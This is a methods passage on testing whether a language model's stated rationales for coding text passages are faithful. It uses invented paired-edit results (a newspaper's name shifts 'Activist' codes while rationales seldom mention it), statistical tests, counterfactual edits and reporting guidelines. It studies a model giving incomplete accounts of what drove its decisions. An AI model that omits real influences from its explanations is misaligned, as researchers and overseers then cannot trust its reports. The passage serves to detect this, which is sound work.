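The decision changed in 40 pairs. With the weekly's name, 30 passages gained the code "Activist" and 10 lost it, so the share with that code rose from 24 to 28 percent.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this. It uses only the pairs that changed. If the name made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so about 20 passages should gain the code and 20 should lose it. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other, the statistic is

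$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = \frac{400}{40} = 10$$

The p-value is about 0.002, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in 1,000 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift is roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points. A small pilot could easily miss an effect of this size. With 100 passages and the same proportions, the counts would be 6 and 2, the statistic would be 2, and p would be about 0.16.

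The team then reads both rationales for each of the 40 changed pairs. In 4 pairs, at least one rationale cites the newspaper as a ground for the decision, a mention rate of 10 percent. This rate slightly understates how often the model cites the newspaper when it affects the decision. The reruns suggest that about 15 of the 40 decisions would have changed anyway, and even complete reasoning need not cite the newspaper in those. If all four citations are in the other 25 pairs, the rate is still only 16 percent.

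The newspaper's name therefore affected this model's codes for these passages, and the rationales usually left it out, so the team can't use them to argue that the source had no effect. But the test doesn't identify which of the 30 gains the name caused, and it doesn't show that the reasons in the rationales were false. It also provides no evidence about other factors, such as the journalist's name or the passage's length.

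A statistic near zero wouldn't prove that the name had no effect, either, because McNemar's test detects only a net shift. If 20 passages had gained the code and 20 had lost it, the statistic would be exactly zero. But 40 changes, compared with 15 in the reruns, would suggest that the name had added the code to some passages and removed it from others. The team should therefore also compare the total number of changes with the number in the reruns.

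The team can fix this problem without using the rationales, by recoding all the passages with the newspaper names removed. It should do so if the study compares newspapers. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can badly bias a regression if its errors are related to the variables in the study.

### Choosing features and counting mentions

A team can't test every feature of a text, so it should start with the variables that the study compares, such as newspaper, year or the gender of the person described. Next, it should test grounds that the codebook rules out, such as Joan Pruitt's reputation for being outspoken. A colleague or another model can suggest more features after reading a few passages. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model do this without seeing any of the decisions, so that it couldn't pick features that happened to line up with them. The team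 shouldn't take its list from the rationales, because the purpose is to find influences that the rationales omit.

Testing a feature may also require more than one kind of edit. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender by changing pronouns in some tests, and first names or an explicit "male" in others. The results for the same model sometimes differed. Someone who doesn't know the results should read a sample of the edited passages to check that nothing else changed. A neutral edit, such as replacing one business daily with another, also helps. If it changes as many codes as the switch to the weekly, the model may be reacting to any small change in the text.

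The more features a team tests, the more likely one is to look influential by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The newspaper result passes if the team tested ten features, which makes the threshold 0.005, but fails if it tested 40, which makes it 0.00125. The count has to include tests with no significant result, so the team should write down its list of features before it codes any edited passages.

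To count mentions, the team needs a rule that separates rationales that give the newspaper as a reason from those that only name it. With only 40 changed pairs, two people can apply the rule to all 80 rationales by hand. They should work independently and report their agreement as kappa. Ideally, rationales from unchanged pairs would be mixed in so that the two people don't know which ones come from changed pairs.

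A larger study may need a language model to judge whether each rationale cites the factor. People should then check a sample of its judgments, including rationales it marked as not citing the factor. Zaman and Srivastava's judge found 31 percent of the mentions. If a judge with that detection rate reported a mention rate of 10 percent, the real rate could be about 32 percent (0.10 / 0.31), assuming every mention it found was genuine.

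### Changing what the reasoning calls decisive

A team can use the newspaper test to look for influences that are missing from the reasoning. It also needs the converse test, in which it changes something described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the code changes.

Suppose the rationale for Pruitt's code gives the signatures as the deciding factor. The team could rewrite the passage so that she is trying to collect 200 recipes for the library's cookbook instead of 2,000 signatures. Unlike a deletion, this keeps the passage about as long and natural as before. For comparison, the team would also change a detail that the rationale doesn't cite, perhaps by making her a retired postal worker instead of a bus driver.

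Suppose the team does this for 100 passages coded "Activist". Changing the evidence that the rationale cited as decisive removes the code from 70 passages, while changing the other detail removes it from 6. In this case, the rationales usually cited evidence that affected the coding.

The 30 passages that kept the code are harder to interpret. As in a deletion test, the rationale may have been wrong, or a second ground may have been enough on its own. In Pruitt's case, the team could also change the tenants' association to a bowling club in the passage. If the code disappears only when both grounds are gone, the signatures may have contributed to the decision, but the rationale's claim that they were decisive was wrong.

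Both tests compare a model's account of its decisions with the decisions it makes when the text changes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly define faithful self-description as consistency between a model's descriptions of its behaviour and its behaviour across many inputs.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the idea into a prediction task. One model answers a question and writes its reasoning. A second model, called the simulator, reads the question, the answer and the reasoning, and predicts what the first model will answer when the question changes. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning. If the reasoning is informative, it should make the predictions more accurate:

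$$\text{value of the reasoning} = \text{accuracy with it} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The comparison matters because many predictions are easy. Anyone who knows the codebook would expect Pruitt to lose the code when the signatures are changed to recipes, regardless of the rationale. In one part of their study, Hase and Potts therefore kept only changed questions on which the two models disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. A coding team could do something similar by asking a colleague to predict the model's codes for borderline passages.

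In another part, they inserted cues into the questions, such as a professor's opinion, and scored two kinds of success. Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognises as influenced. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it recognises as uninfluenced. The overall score is

$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

If a model cited the cue every time, a simulator that relied on those citations would have perfect recall but zero specificity, so $G$ would be zero. A mention rate would not penalize this. In the newspaper example, the team should also read rationales from some of the 460 unchanged pairs. If 10 percent of those pairs cite the newspaper as well, the team cannot use a citation to tell whether the newspaper changed the code.

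Hase and Potts used these scores to train models to write more informative reasoning. Training raised $G$ by about 35 points in the tests with cues, more than describing the test to the model or asking for more reasoning did. On more varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues against an answer. Even a model trained this way might report features that made it more likely to choose a code and omit those that made it less likely, so a team should test both kinds.

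### What reporting guidelines ask for

Current guidelines mostly cover how a study ran its model and checked the codes. *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues for the behavioural and social sciences, has 14 items. A panel of 80 experts approved each item with more than two thirds of the votes. The items cover the exact model version, prompts, settings, number of runs, human validation, and whether a reasoning mode was on and at what level. Conversation transcripts didn't get enough votes and are optional. No item covers whether the researchers saved or tested the model's stated reasoning.

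McLaren and colleagues list seven things that every study should report:

- the model
- its numerical precision
- the prompt
- the sampling settings
- whether the prompt contained examples
- the hardware
- the time and energy used

Stated reasoning isn't on this list either, even though their own experiment compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The software engineering guidelines call for preserving more of the text. They require studies to publish their prompts and recommend publishing full logs of prompts and responses, which would include any rationales. For systems that use external tools, they also require researchers to report the model's reasoning separately from what the tools did.

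Camuffo and colleagues come closest to asking for a test. They tell researchers to treat rationales as notes rather than data, and to check a sample to see whether each rationale agrees with its code. This would catch a passage coded "Activist" whose rationale argues that the person isn't one. But a plausible, false rationale would pass this check, and it would also pass review by a second model.

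These gaps are reasonable for a study that asks only for codes or throws the rationales away. A study that presents rationales as documentation should report which kind of text it saved and how it tested it. With the invented results above and an invented kappa, a methods section could say:

> The model wrote a rationale before each code, and we saved all rationales and chains of thought. Kappa with held-out human codes was 0.71. When we recoded 500 unchanged passages, 3 percent of the decisions on "Activist" changed. We tested ten features we had chosen in advance. Changing the newspaper's name shifted "Activist" by 4 points, and the rationales cited the newspaper in 4 of the 40 pairs that changed. We found no significant net shift for the other nine features. We quote rationales as examples of what the model wrote, not as explanations of its decisions.

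### Wording the claims

Most overstatements about stated reasoning come from a few words, especially "because". The table pairs some common sentences with the evidence they need:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model gave this reason." | The saved text |
| "The reason fits the codebook." | A person's comparison of the passage, the reason and the definition |
| "The newspaper's name affected the codes." | A paired-edit test |
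| "The model coded it so because she was collecting signatures." | Repeated runs of this passage with and without the signatures |
| "The newspaper's name played no part." | More than any test can supply |

To check the sentence with "because", a team could have the model code Pruitt's original passage 20 times and the recipe version 20 times. If the model applies "Activist" 19 times to the original and twice to the recipe version, the sentence fairly states one cause, though there may be others. If deleting "outspoken" also makes the model apply the code less often, an accurate account has to mention both causes.

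Saying that the newspaper played no part would be too strong even if a test found no net shift. If 20 decisions had moved in each direction, the confidence interval for the net shift would run from about −2.5 to 2.5 points. The team could then write that any net shift was probably smaller than 2.5 points, and that effects in opposite directions might have cancelled out.

In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a model gave a student's study goal a higher score for specificity than the experts did, and explained that the goal was "specific, measurable, and actionable". They concluded that the model was assessing measurability and actionability as well as specificity. The evidence shows only that those qualities appeared in the model's explanation. They could test their conclusion by removing the student's answer about how to measure progress, keeping the goal unchanged, and checking whether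 the score falls. After they revised the prompt, agreement with the experts rose from 0.22 to 0.89. That is a good reason to keep the revised prompt, but it doesn't show that measurability had raised the original score.
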